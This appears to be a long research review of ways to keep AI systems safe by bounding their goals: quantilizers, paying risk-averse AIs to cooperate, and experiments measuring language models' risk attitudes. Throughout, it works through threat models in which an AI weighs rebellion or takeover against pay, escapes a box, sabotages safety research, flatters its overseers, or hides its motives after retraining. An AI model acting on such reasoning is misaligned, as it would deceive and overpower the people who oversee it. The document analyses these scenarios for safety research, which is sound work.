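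*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives such agents a rule for choosing among plans that keep the expected totals of several quantities within a target range. The agent chooses using performance and safety criteria, so it could prefer the plan that used the least energy, for instance. That preference would give it a reason to leave spare resources alone, but other criteria could have different effects. An agent that tried as hard as it could to minimise its side effects might go to extremes to do so.

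A satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable outcomes isn't necessarily safer than a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, discuss a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player either dies, survives to eat a cherry, or survives to eat an apple. Suppose we assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six possible orders. A maximiser chooses death in two of the six. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 5 finds death acceptable in four, but picks it only half of those times, so both agents survive in two-thirds of cases on average. Turner and Tadepalli prove that many kinds of decision rule tend to keep options open in this way. Their proof counts shuffled goals, so Thorstad's objection to that method applies here too.

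Quantilizers are a more promising kind of satisficer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would probably do, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that its expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If human painters would do something disastrous once in a million jobs, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. It might well check the paint twice, but it is very unlikely to turn the Earth into a fortress for the car, because hardly any human painter would.

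The protection weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If each job has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 jobs is 63%. If the agent quantilizes each of five steps separately instead of the plan as a whole, the limit on harm rises from 100 times the baseline to ten billion times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that harms are independent.

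MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid handing its work to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under its trusted distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. That question is harder now that people routinely delegate work to AI agents, because an accurate record of human behaviour would include a lot of delegation. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, the *Risk-Averse AIs* author called training a quantilizer an open problem.

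Developers would also have to decide how selective to make the agent. Picking from a smaller top fraction seems to improve performance, but according to *Embedded Agency* it also raises the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect measure of what people want will cause a catastrophe unless that measure contains an astronomical amount of information. Yet even some measures with very little information would let a sufficiently constrained agent improve on present performance. A safe and useful setting can therefore exist, but developers would have to find it without going past it.

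## Paying an AI whose utility is bounded

Developers who can't be sure what an AI wants could still pay it to cooperate. If its utility is bounded, a modest payment may give it most of what it could ever gain, and it would then have a lot to lose from a failed attempt to seize more. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested this as a fallback in case nobody could build robustly safe AIs. Developers would build AIs whose demands could be met with few resources, and would credibly commit to meeting them.

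The idea is meant for AIs that might defeat people but can't count on it. Suppose such an AI has a chance q of taking over, which would bring it a prize of W, while failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a chance p that its developers will pay it x. With the utility of nothing set to 0, it prefers to cooperate when

p × u(x) > q × u(W)

If p is 51%, q is 50% and utility is linear, x must be more than 98% of W. The scheme is affordable only if u(x) is close to u(W) for some small x.

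### Copies of a genome

Shulman developed the idea with Anna Salamon, a colleague at what is now MIRI, for a 2011 conference. MIRI (2014) later released a recording. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon describes an AI in a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it stays, it gets a reward. It stays only if it values the reward more than 80% as much as the universe.

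Salamon then imagines AIs that want copies of a particular genome, with utility that plateaus at n copies. Each AI can choose between a trillionth of the universe for certain and a 10% chance of all of it. If n is small, the trillionth is enough for all n copies, and the gamble is worth only a tenth as much. If n is the number of copies that the whole universe can hold, the gamble is worth 100 billion times as much as the trillionth. The AI prefers the gamble once n exceeds ten times the number of copies that a trillionth of the universe can hold.

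Salamon suggests that an even larger n could make the AI more cautious. Suppose n is 10^200, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the AI assigns a probability of 10^-20 to unknown physics that would let it make that many copies. That possibility is worth 10^180 copies on average, so the AI cares about almost nothing except finding the new physics. Physics experiments have diminishing returns, so owning more of the universe might not help much with the search, and the AI might prefer the safe share.

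The returns would have to diminish extremely fast for the AI to prefer the trillionth, though. The trillionth is the better choice only if it gives the AI more than a tenth of the chance of success that the whole universe would. If the chance rose with the square root of resources, the trillionth would give only a millionth of the chance that the whole universe would. Shulman's abstract for the talk, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, says that diverse utility functions lead to risk aversion in resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". The exceptions include any AI that wants as many of something as ordinary physics allows, so the class may be wider than "narrow" suggests.

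Salamon also points out that risk aversion lets both sides gain from a deal. Two risk-averse parties would rather split the universe in half than flip a coin for all of it. Salamon admits that people might break their promises, or that society might become too unstable to keep them, and says that humanity should not rely entirely on the scheme. Small promises that people can keep quickly would be easier to believe.

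### The $394 offer

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill calculated how small the promised payments could be for an AI with the CARA utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w). Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. In the main example, the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and its developers have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay.

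However large the prize, success is worth at most 1 to this AI, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. The AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This means e^(−0.01x) must be less than 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. It brings the AI to just over 98% of its maximum utility, and the last 2% isn't worth lowering its chance of success by one percentage point.

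In general, the payment has to be more than (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)), which gives these amounts for an α of 0.01:

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Smallest payment that works |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | $22 |
| 99% | 50% | $70 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 50% | 50% | none |

If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought estimates that this is about 0.1% of what leading companies charge for the same amount of their best models' output. It recommends paying every running copy of an AI, since a copy may not care about money paid to the others. It also recommends paying tens to thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them.

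The level of risk aversion doesn't have to be exactly right. With an α of a millionth, the AI would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superintelligent labour. But too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI with an α above about 0.072, unlike the one in the example, would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting $394.

The last row of the table shows a limit that Thornley and MacAskill concede. Once the AI is at least as confident of taking over as of getting paid, no practical payment will secure its cooperation. They expect developers to have weaker AIs, or the same AI at an earlier stage of training, before that point. These AIs might suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test, and they could help make later AIs safe. Trust matters so much because raising p, the AI's confidence of being paid,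 from 51% to 99% lowers the price and also nearly doubles the chance of a successful takeover that the AI will pass up.

### Why the form of the utility function matters

Forethought prefers CARA to other kinds of risk aversion partly because CARA is bounded, but the hyperbolic curve is also bounded and would work much worse.

An AI with the hyperbolic utility function w/(100 + w) would need $5,000 for the deal that costs $393 with the exponential one. Now suppose each AI has saved $10,000, which it would keep even if a rebellion failed. The exponential AI still needs only $393 more, because its attitude to a given gamble doesn't change with wealth. The hyperbolic AI needs another $505,000. Every payment would raise the price of the next one. (If a failed rebellion would cost the AIs their savings, the savings would work as a deposit, and neither would need any further payment.)

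CARA preferences are also easier to train because they don't depend on wealth. Developers can tell which gamble an AI should choose without knowing how much it thinks it owns or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. Thornley and MacAskill also expect an AI to keep CARA preferences after reflecting on them. Some risk-averse agents would refuse a bet once but accept a long series of the same bet, so many copies of such an AI might agree to gamble together. A CARA agent that refuses a bet also refuses any number of independent repetitions of it.

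An AI this easily satisfied might still keep working for pay, even though at $1,000 another dollar adds only about half a millionth of a unit of utility. Thornley and MacAskill argue that these numbers represent how the AI chooses between gambles, and that people work less as they get richer because they also care about effort. If training can produce an AI that doesn't mind effort, that AI gives up nothing it values by earning another dollar, so even a tiny gain is enough to keep it working.

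### Adding other goals

The $394 offer works for an AI whose whole utility function is a single exponential curve. An AI with many goals could require a very different payment.

A thousand identical exponential goals cause little trouble. Their risk tolerances add up, so together the goals act like a single goal with a risk tolerance of $100,000. The payment rises to 100,000 × ln 51, or about $393,000 ($393 per goal), which is a wage of about $108 a day.

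One goal that saturates slowly can do more to make an AI rebel than a thousand that saturate quickly. Suppose the AI has a fast exponential goal worth at most 1 and a slow bounded goal worth at most ω. A few hundred dollars barely advances the slow goal, but the whole prize would satisfy it. Rebelling is then worth 0.5 × (1 + ω), while cooperating for a modest payment is worth at most 0.51, so the AI rebels if ω is above 0.02.

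If the AI's goal is unbounded, the size of the prize, W dollars, also matters. If the AI gets an extra ε units of utility from every dollar, rebelling is worth 0.5 × (1 + εW), so a modest payment fails once εW is above 0.02. For a prize of a quadrillion dollars (10^15), an ε just above 2 × 10^-17 is enough.

In the table, the slow bounded goal follows a hyperbolic curve that reaches half its ceiling at a trillion dollars, and the linear goal adds 10^-17 units of utility per dollar. The chances are still 51% and 50%.

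| Added to one exponential goal | Prize | Smallest payment that works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any size | $393 |
| Slow bounded goal, weight 0.01 | unlimited | $462 |
| Slow bounded goal, weight 0.1 | unlimited | about $3.6 trillion |
| Linear goal | $10^15 | $462 |
| Linear goal | $10^17 | 96% of the prize |

The slow bounded goal with a weight of 0.1 still has a finite price, $3.6 trillion, but the AI would hardly believe such an offer. The weights of slow goals also add up, so twenty with a weight of 0.001 each would together reach the threshold. If the AI has messy goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the total weight of the goals that a salary can't serve matters more than how many there are.

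More trust helps with bounded goals. A modest payment can work as long as ω, the slow goal's weight relative to the exponential one, is below p/q − 1, where p is the chance of payment and q is the chance that rebellion succeeds. If p is 99% and q is 50%, the slow goal could have almost as much weight as the exponential one. With a linear goal, the same increase in trust raises the largest safe prize about fiftyfold, but the AI would still reject any offer if the prize were large enough.

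Forethought argues that training might prevent such leftovers if developers pay the AI in real money, which could buy whatever else it wanted. An AI trained to be risk-averse only about points that developers controlled could still want paperclips without limit. But a rational AI that valued only paperclips, and valued each one equally, would have to act against its own goal to make cautious choices about money, so training would probably change the goal. This is persuasive for an AI with only a linear goal, but it doesn't help with a faint linear goal alongside an exponential one. That AI already makes the right choices when it is poor and the stakes are small, so training on such choices would do practically nothing to remove the linear goal.

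Developers could look for the linear part by giving the AI more money and offering it the same gamble again. A purely exponential AI with an α of 0.01 always refuses a coin flip to win $110 or lose $100. The AI with the added linear goal also refuses it with $500, but accepts it with $5,000, because above about $3,450 the linear goal determines what another dollar is worth to it. The slow bounded goal would produce the same change, so the test couldn't distinguish it from the linear goal. The test also assumes that the AI follows its utility function very precisely and doesn't disguise its choices. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* experimentally investigates a separate question, whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones.

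### Whether deals only postpone a rebellion

In an online discussion of the Forethought paper in June and July 2026, one commenter suggested that developers might be better off with risk-neutral AIs. Those AIs might attempt takeovers that were very unlikely to succeed, and the failures would warn everybody. Risk-averse AIs might accept deals, or do nothing, until they were strong enough to win.

Thornley replied that this means accepting a real danger in order to get a warning. Risk-neutral AIs would rebel only if they had a realistic chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and the attempt would have to get quite far before it convinced anybody. Even then, people might dismiss it as one company's mistake. Developers could get evidence more safely by paying for it. Anyone with access to an AI could give it some money, promise that it would face no consequences, and tell it to donate the money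 to a certain charity. If it spent the money on paperclips, it would reveal its goals. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also worried about losing warning shots and got a similar answer.

The commenter still thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a strange purchase, which seems right. But the commenter also thought risk-averse AIs would probably be better overall, perhaps with some risk-neutral ones for experiments. A more practical worry was that companies wouldn't want to use a model that had openly accepted a deal. They might retrain it until it stopped accepting deals, and the resulting model might have worse motives and hide them.

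Deals postpone the problem, but the AI's chance of success may eventually exceed its trust in the developers. The value of deals depends on what developers do with the extra time. Forethought suggests paying AIs to do safety research, find security flaws, monitor other AIs and reveal secret signals between AIs.

### Buying honest work

An AI that plans to rebel later has a reason to do safety research badly. Suppose good work on some task would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that a linear AI would need almost 2% of the universe to make up for this, whereas the AI with an α of 0.01 would need $1.99. To make such a deal, developers must be able to tell good work from bad.

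In the discussion of the Forethought paper, the researcher Steven Byrnes objected that paying an AI could make things worse when people can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is advising people on how to control a much more powerful successor. It can give flattering advice that they will certainly accept, which earns it $500 before the successor destroys everything. It can give honest advice, which they may reject, and then it gets nothing and the successor takes over. Or it can rebel, with a 50% chance of success. The more the AI cares about the $500, the more attractive flattery becomes. Honest advice is better for the AI than rebelling only if people are more than 50% likely to accept it.

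Thornley answered that these conclusions follow from paying the AI only when people accept its plan. Developers could instead pay it $500 for following instructions and doing nothing suspicious, whatever they thought of the plan. They could add a bonus years later if people had survived and come to approve of the work. Honest advice would then earn at least as much as flattery, and possibly more.

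This corrects the direction of the incentive but leaves it weak. With $500, the AI already has 99.3% of its maximum utility, so even a certain and unlimited bonus would add only 0.7%. If the AI cared only about its pay, it would give up the bonus to avoid an extra 1% chance of losing the $500 because its honest advice looked suspicious. A smaller basic payment would let the bonus add more utility, and this is possible if the AI trusts its developers. At 99% trust, the basic payment only has to be about $70, and the bonus could then add as much as about half of the maximum utility.

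### Good goals and outside offers

Another commenter, who had reviewed a draft, objected that risk aversion conflicts with the goals developers want an AI to have. An AI that runs a large company or tries to coordinate a slowdown in AI development has to take some risks to get resources. Forethought points out that hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to take more risks with the fund's. Risk aversion is also meant as a failsafe. Developers would train the AI to have good goals, and the payments would matter mainly if that failed.

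Thornley and MacAskill accept that the conflict is real for some goals. If an AI cared only about human welfare and had exponential (CARA) utility in it, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do a lot of good but slightly raised the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. They therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

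Pay reduces this problem because the AI could use it to soften a disaster. If the AI expects to receive and spend its pay in 90% of the disasters it fears, it will follow instructions that make a disaster up to about ten times as likely. But if disasters start out very unlikely, an instruction could easily make them a thousand times as likely, and the AI would then need to expect to receive and spend its pay in more than 99.9% of them.

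The reviewer also thought that outsiders could easily manipulate risk-averse AIs. Forethought replies that such an AI cares more about how credible an offer is than how large it is. If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394, and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay it anything, it refuses the outsider even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

The same arithmetic applies to any outsider whom the AI trusts slightly more than the developers. If the AI had to choose between the offers and gave the outsider a 53% chance of paying, the outsider could win it over with $290. The developers couldn't fix this by offering more, because even if they offered $10,000, the outsider would need only about $330. The scheme's safety is therefore limited by the developers' reputation, which they can strengthen by building a long record of paying.

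### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Paying an AI money is useful when developers don't know what it wants. If they do know, they may be able to provide it directly. In a Redwood Research essay on satiating cheap preferences, Alex Mallen gives the example of an AI that wants a high score for each task. Developers could compute a training update from a perfect score without using the updated model. If the AI cares only about the score and the update, this satisfies it and costs developers very little.

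Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. Wanting food is compatible with being a good person, but almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to let people eat without doing either. An AI that didn't have to worry about its score might also do more careful work on problems that nobody could check.

Developers would give the AI real choices on typical tasks to find a reward that it liked about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wanted most. They would give it that reward whenever it appeared to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good performance. For the AI with an α of 0.01, the reward would be about $461 if the cheap outcome it wanted most was money. An AI with only cheap preferences would then rebel only if its chance of success was more than 99% of its confidence that the developers would deliver the reward.

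The method relies on the AI revealing its preferences. When Mallen tried it on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having any. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with another $5 for completing the task, and Mallen made the donation. It's unclear whether the model had no preferences to reveal or thought it shouldn't have them. The method also can't handle a preference that applies across all tasks, such as a model wanting its developers to store it permanently. The developers will either store the model or not, so they can't honestly repeat an experiment on that preference.

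Some preferences are harder to satisfy than they sound. An AI might want high scores because they would give it influence over later models, or it might care about things far away or in the distant future, where developers have little control. Mallen also admits that the approach fails if the AI is very confident of taking over, doesn't believe that developers will keep paying, or has other goals that are hard to satisfy.

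Mallen's example of hard-to-satisfy goals is an AI that is "90% cheaply-satisfied and 10% ambitiously misaligned". Satisfying the easy 90% could leave the ambitious 10% to determine nearly everything the AI does, just as well-fed citizens who hate their government have more time to organise against it. But the AI would still have reason to avoid losing what it had. If the percentages are weights in a sum, and the AI is 99% sure that its developers will keep satisfying the easy part, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 88%. It would still act on its ambitious goals whenever it thought nobody could catch it.

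## Language models given goals with a target level

Deals like the $394 offer work only if an AI behaves as though its utility were bounded. A language model learns its behaviour from text and from feedback on its answers, not from a utility function that someone has written. But researchers can give a model a goal with a limit and see whether it stops there. They can also offer it gambles and work out how much it seems to value another dollar.

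### When too much is as bad as too little

The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas studies goals modelled on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar near a set level. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) proposed testing AI agents on such goals in small grid worlds. A later benchmark leaves out the grid, so a language model only has to handle a few numbers.

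A homeostatic goal differs from a plateau because extra units do harm rather than add nothing. A simple scoring rule is −(x − 100)², where x is the current level and 100 is the target, so levels of 90 and 110 both score −100. The benchmark's rewards also follow an upside-down U, but small deviations from the target carry no penalty. The penalty for excess copies biology, where too much of something can damage what it was supposed to help, as when a person dies from drinking far too much water.

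A homeostatic agent that has eaten enough has a reason to refuse more food, even if the food is free. It might still want to stockpile food, since uneaten food doesn't affect its level.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, four kinds of task:

- Keep one bodily level near its target by deciding how much to eat, while random changes push the level up and down.
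- Do the same for two independent levels at once.
- Divide up to ten units per step between two goals, each of which gives smaller rewards the more the model has already collected for it.
- Harvest potatoes from a stock that regrows faster when more of it remains.

Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step it saw the new amounts and its reward.

Both models mostly kept a single level under control. With the potatoes, GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then harvested too little, often cycling pointlessly between two, three and four potatoes. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed regrowth, but it never used up the stock.

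The models did much worse on the tasks with two goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that failures were frequent but that some runs went well to the end. They don't report total scores, because they wanted to show how models fail rather than rank them. The table gives five of the failed runs they published.

| Task | Model | Start of the runaway phase | What the model then did | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
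| Two target levels | GPT-4o mini | step 31 | kept raising its intake of B, usually by 5 at a time | B 10,978 above target |
| Two target levels | GPT-4o mini | step 42 | kept consuming B although it was above target | B 227 above target |
| Two target levels | GPT-4o mini | step 67 | took 5 units of B at nearly every step | B 131 above target |
| Diminishing returns | Claude 3.5 Haiku | step 11 | gave all ten units to A | A 1,076, B 154 |
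| Diminishing returns, with a hint to balance | GPT-4o mini | step 6 | gave all ten units to B | A 125, B 1,105 |

In the last two runs, the models violated the rule that marginal utilities should be equal. If the reward for each goal were logarithmic, another unit for the goal Claude neglected would have been worth about seven times as much as another unit for the one it favoured. Claude would have earned about three quarters of the gain from an even split. The one-sentence hint that balancing the two goals was beneficial helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure.

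### Maximising or repeating

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suspect that language models only appear to have several bounded goals, and are "actually still biased towards being single-objective and open-ended unbounded". If they are right, that is a problem for anyone trying to build an AI that stops when it has enough. But the published runs could also have less alarming explanations.

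In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini kept level A within about ten units of its target throughout. When A fell too low, the model usually added a sensible amount. When A was fine, it took more of B than the last time: 15, 20, 25, 30 and eventually 325. These answers look much more like a continued number sequence than an attempt to get as much of B as possible. The supply was unlimited and the model could answer with any whole number, so it could have asked for a trillion units at the first step.

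The other two overshoots are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model couldn't choose a negative amount. If it ate too much, it had to wait for random changes to bring the level down. Those changes ranged from −7 to 5 in the published extracts, which suggests an average of about −1. At that average, a model that answered with random numbers from 0 to 10 would have finished about 400 above the target, further than either of these runs, so an overshoot in this task could come from confusion as well as greed.

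The runs with diminishing returns don't show models seeking unlimited resources either. The models collected ten units at every step, as they were supposed to, but divided them incorrectly.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations. The models may be imitating their own earlier answers. They may also have kept a habit of maximising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and more reward is normally better. A third possibility is that training simply adds up the rewards for different qualities, so a model never learns why balance matters. This could explain why a model would allow an uneven split between goals, but not why it balances two goals for several steps and then abandons one, or why it would keep eating when more food lowers its reward.

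A fourth suggestion is that long, repetitive tasks push a model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour, a little like boredom or stress in people. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the runs with a single target were also 100 steps long and mostly went well. The models also had plenty of room left in their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

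Misunderstood instructions may account for part of the problem. The prompt for the two-level task mentions a "hysteresis range" in which deviations aren't penalised, but never says plainly that eating too much is bad. The success of the balancing hint also suggests that the models hadn't fully worked out what diminishing returns implied. Still, many runs began well, whereas a model that had misread its instructions should have failed from the start.

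Repetition seems to be the best explanation of the steadily rising sequence, and a later version of *BioBlue* favours it too. It is still unclear why repetition would happen only with several goals. Researchers could test the explanation fairly simply by deleting the models' earlier answers, which the models didn't need for these tasks because each new message included the current levels. Repetition would be the likely cause if the models then behaved well, while a habit of maximising would be more plausible if they still overshot.

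Researchers at Anthropic have proposed a measure that could also help test whether a model has a real drive to maximise. It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes are entirely random. A real drive to maximise should produce a score near 0. In the published *BioBlue* runs, the mistakes start at very different steps but then follow a few familiar patterns, so the score might fall somewhere in between.

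Both models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the far more capable models of 2026. Those models might well keep two numbers near 100. That would show that they can follow an instruction to stop, but not whether they would stop without one.

### How much models value another dollar

Gambles test a model's appetite for money more directly. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked current models to choose between a sure amount of money and a coin flip. The coin flip paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched between the two options. A model that switches at $85 when the coin flip averages $100 gives up 15% of the average payout to avoid the risk.

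These percentages can be compared with the curves in the table of five shapes. The calculation assumes that the prize is all the money the agent will have and that the curves have the same $100 scale as before.

| Model or curve | Share given up, average prize $10 | Share given up, average prize $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
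| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Linear curve | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithm | 1% | 13% |
| Hyperbolic curve | 2% | 25% |
| Exponential curve | 1% | 50% |

An agent would have bounded utility if it gave up clearly more than 13% at every stake above some high level, and unbounded utility if it always gave up clearly less. At $10 million, Sonnet 5 is on the bounded side of this threshold and GPT-5.6 Sol is on the unbounded side, while Opus 5 and Gemini are too close to it to call. No model comes near the exponential curve that Forethought recommends.

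The test stops at $10 million, so it can't establish that Sonnet 5 has a ceiling on how much money it seeks, which depends on what happens at every larger amount. The models may also be copying people, who tend to become more cautious as the stakes rise, or their safety training may have taught them to be careful with large sums. Mikaelson and colleagues mention both possibilities but can't tell them apart.

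Another of their experiments suggests that some of the models' caution is on behalf of the user. They offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none, and varied who would receive them. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that only compared averages would switch from the gamble to the sure amount at about 9.5. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 when the tokens were for itself and at 7.8 when they were for a person. Opus 5 switched at 9.1 and 8.0, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 regardless of who received the tokens.

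Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models that the tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores (the processors that AI runs on) the recipient got. Opus 5 became more cautious, both for itself and for another AI, and Kimi K3 became more cautious for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini became neither more nor less cautious. None of this suggests that models take large risks to get computing power. The caution also doesn't show that they have little use for it, because someone who badly needs money may prefer a sure payment too. The models didn't know how many cores a token was worth, so the experiment can't show whether the thousandth core matters less to them than the first.

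Newer models are often closer to comparing averages. OpenAI's full-size models switched at 7.6 tokens in the GPT-4.1 generation, 9.3 in GPT-5.1 and 9.5 in GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more likely to treat the question as an arithmetic problem, though a growing appetite for resources could produce the same pattern, since an agent with a linear goal also compares averages. Older models came closer to comparing averages when they could see all the options together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the arithmetic easier. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) similarly found that reasoning models choose more rationally than conversational ones, and that training in mathematical reasoning seems to be a key difference between them.

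The results differed again in realistic stories. When a bad result would close a bridge or lead to a bank's seizure, some models refused to risk crossing the threshold, however the researchers rephrased the question. When a bad result only meant less revenue or fewer trips, the answers were much easier to change. In some of these stories, most of the change came from the sentence "your goal is to maximize X", so a model's apparent appetite can depend on a few words in the prompt.

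### From hundred-dollar gambles to astronomical ones

Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse. Developers can afford to train an AI only on small gambles, but its caution would have to hold for prizes far larger than $10 million, including control of the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, by Kristina Zhang, Elliott Thornley and colleagues, reports a first test of whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones.

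Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger and told it to think of these sums as correspondingly huge amounts of resources. One option represented cooperating and offered a better chance of a smaller reward than another option, which represented rebelling. Before training, the model cooperated about 2% of the time.

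Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised this to about 70%, and so did a method called tie training. Direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52%. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity as it runs, reached 39%. The team found similar effects in other small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The caution also partly carried over to gambles about computing time and about saving lives.

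Raising the cooperation rate from 2% to 70% across such a range is impressive for a small model, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a poor safeguard. If a model cooperates 70% of the time and its choices are independent, it has less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of choosing for itself. It preferred the properly cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons, though recognising a cautious answer is easier than giving one.

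Training on small gambles would do little to remove a weak linear goal, and it would also barely distinguish the exponential curve from the logarithm. An agent with the exponential curve would swap an even chance of $100 or nothing for any sure amount above $38, and an agent with the logarithmic curve would swap it for any amount above about $41. Their choices differ when the stakes are very large. Given a 51% chance of $394 or a 50% chance of 10^77 dollars, the exponential agent picks the $394 gamble and the logarithmic agent picks the other. The 30% failure rate might come from a wrong curve such as the logarithm, but it might also come from a lingering habit of comparing average payoffs or from inconsistency.

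*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tried to give models a cautious character instead of training them on particular choices. This training made models with 9 to 31 billion parameters more risk-averse in unfamiliar settings. The token budget (roughly, the amount of training text) mattered far more than anything else the study varied. The study leaves open whether the resulting preferences are consistent enough for developers to buy the models' cooperation.

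Training on choices can also change how a model describes itself. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues briefly fine-tuned GPT-4o on gambles in which the correct answer was always the cautious one. The examples never mentioned attitudes to risk, yet the model afterwards described itself as cautious, and a version trained on bold choices described itself as bold. The models' descriptions matched what they had learned to do, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask AIs about their preferences. But the choices and the description came from the same short training run, so their agreement is little help in predicting what the model would do with real power. The experiment also shows how easily anyone who can fine-tune a model can change its attitude to risk.

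### What a choice on paper can show

A language model that picks the safe gamble shows that it can apply a cautious rule to a written question. This is evidence of a saturating goal only if the model would apply the same rule when the resources were real. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent. Their gambles also all had even odds, but an AI considering rebellion might face a small chance of an enormous prize.

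Language models may not have a single utility function. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted several standard utility functions to models' choices. These described instruction-tuned models reasonably well, but none worked for models before that training or models further trained on human feedback. When Mikaelson and colleagues changed which option came first, Opus 5's switching point moved by almost a full token, out of about ten. Choices that depend on the order of the options are hard to describe with a single utility function.

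The *BioBlue* tasks have a different limitation. The models' goals came from the prompt, and their rewards were numbers in a message that had no effect on the models themselves. When GPT-4o mini accumulated a surplus of almost 11,000 units, it failed to carry out a bounded goal it had been given. That failure matters a great deal to anyone who uses such a model to run a greenhouse or dose a patient, but it is little evidence that the model wanted the surplus, particularly since every extra unit lowered its score.

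Better evidence would come from agents that handle real resources. A researcher could ask an agent to raise $500 for a project and leave another $500 within easy reach. If the agent took the extra money, the researcher could then make it harder to get, for example by requiring an hour of tedious work or a small breach of the rules. An agent that took the money only when it was easy to get would be much less worrying than one that took it even then.
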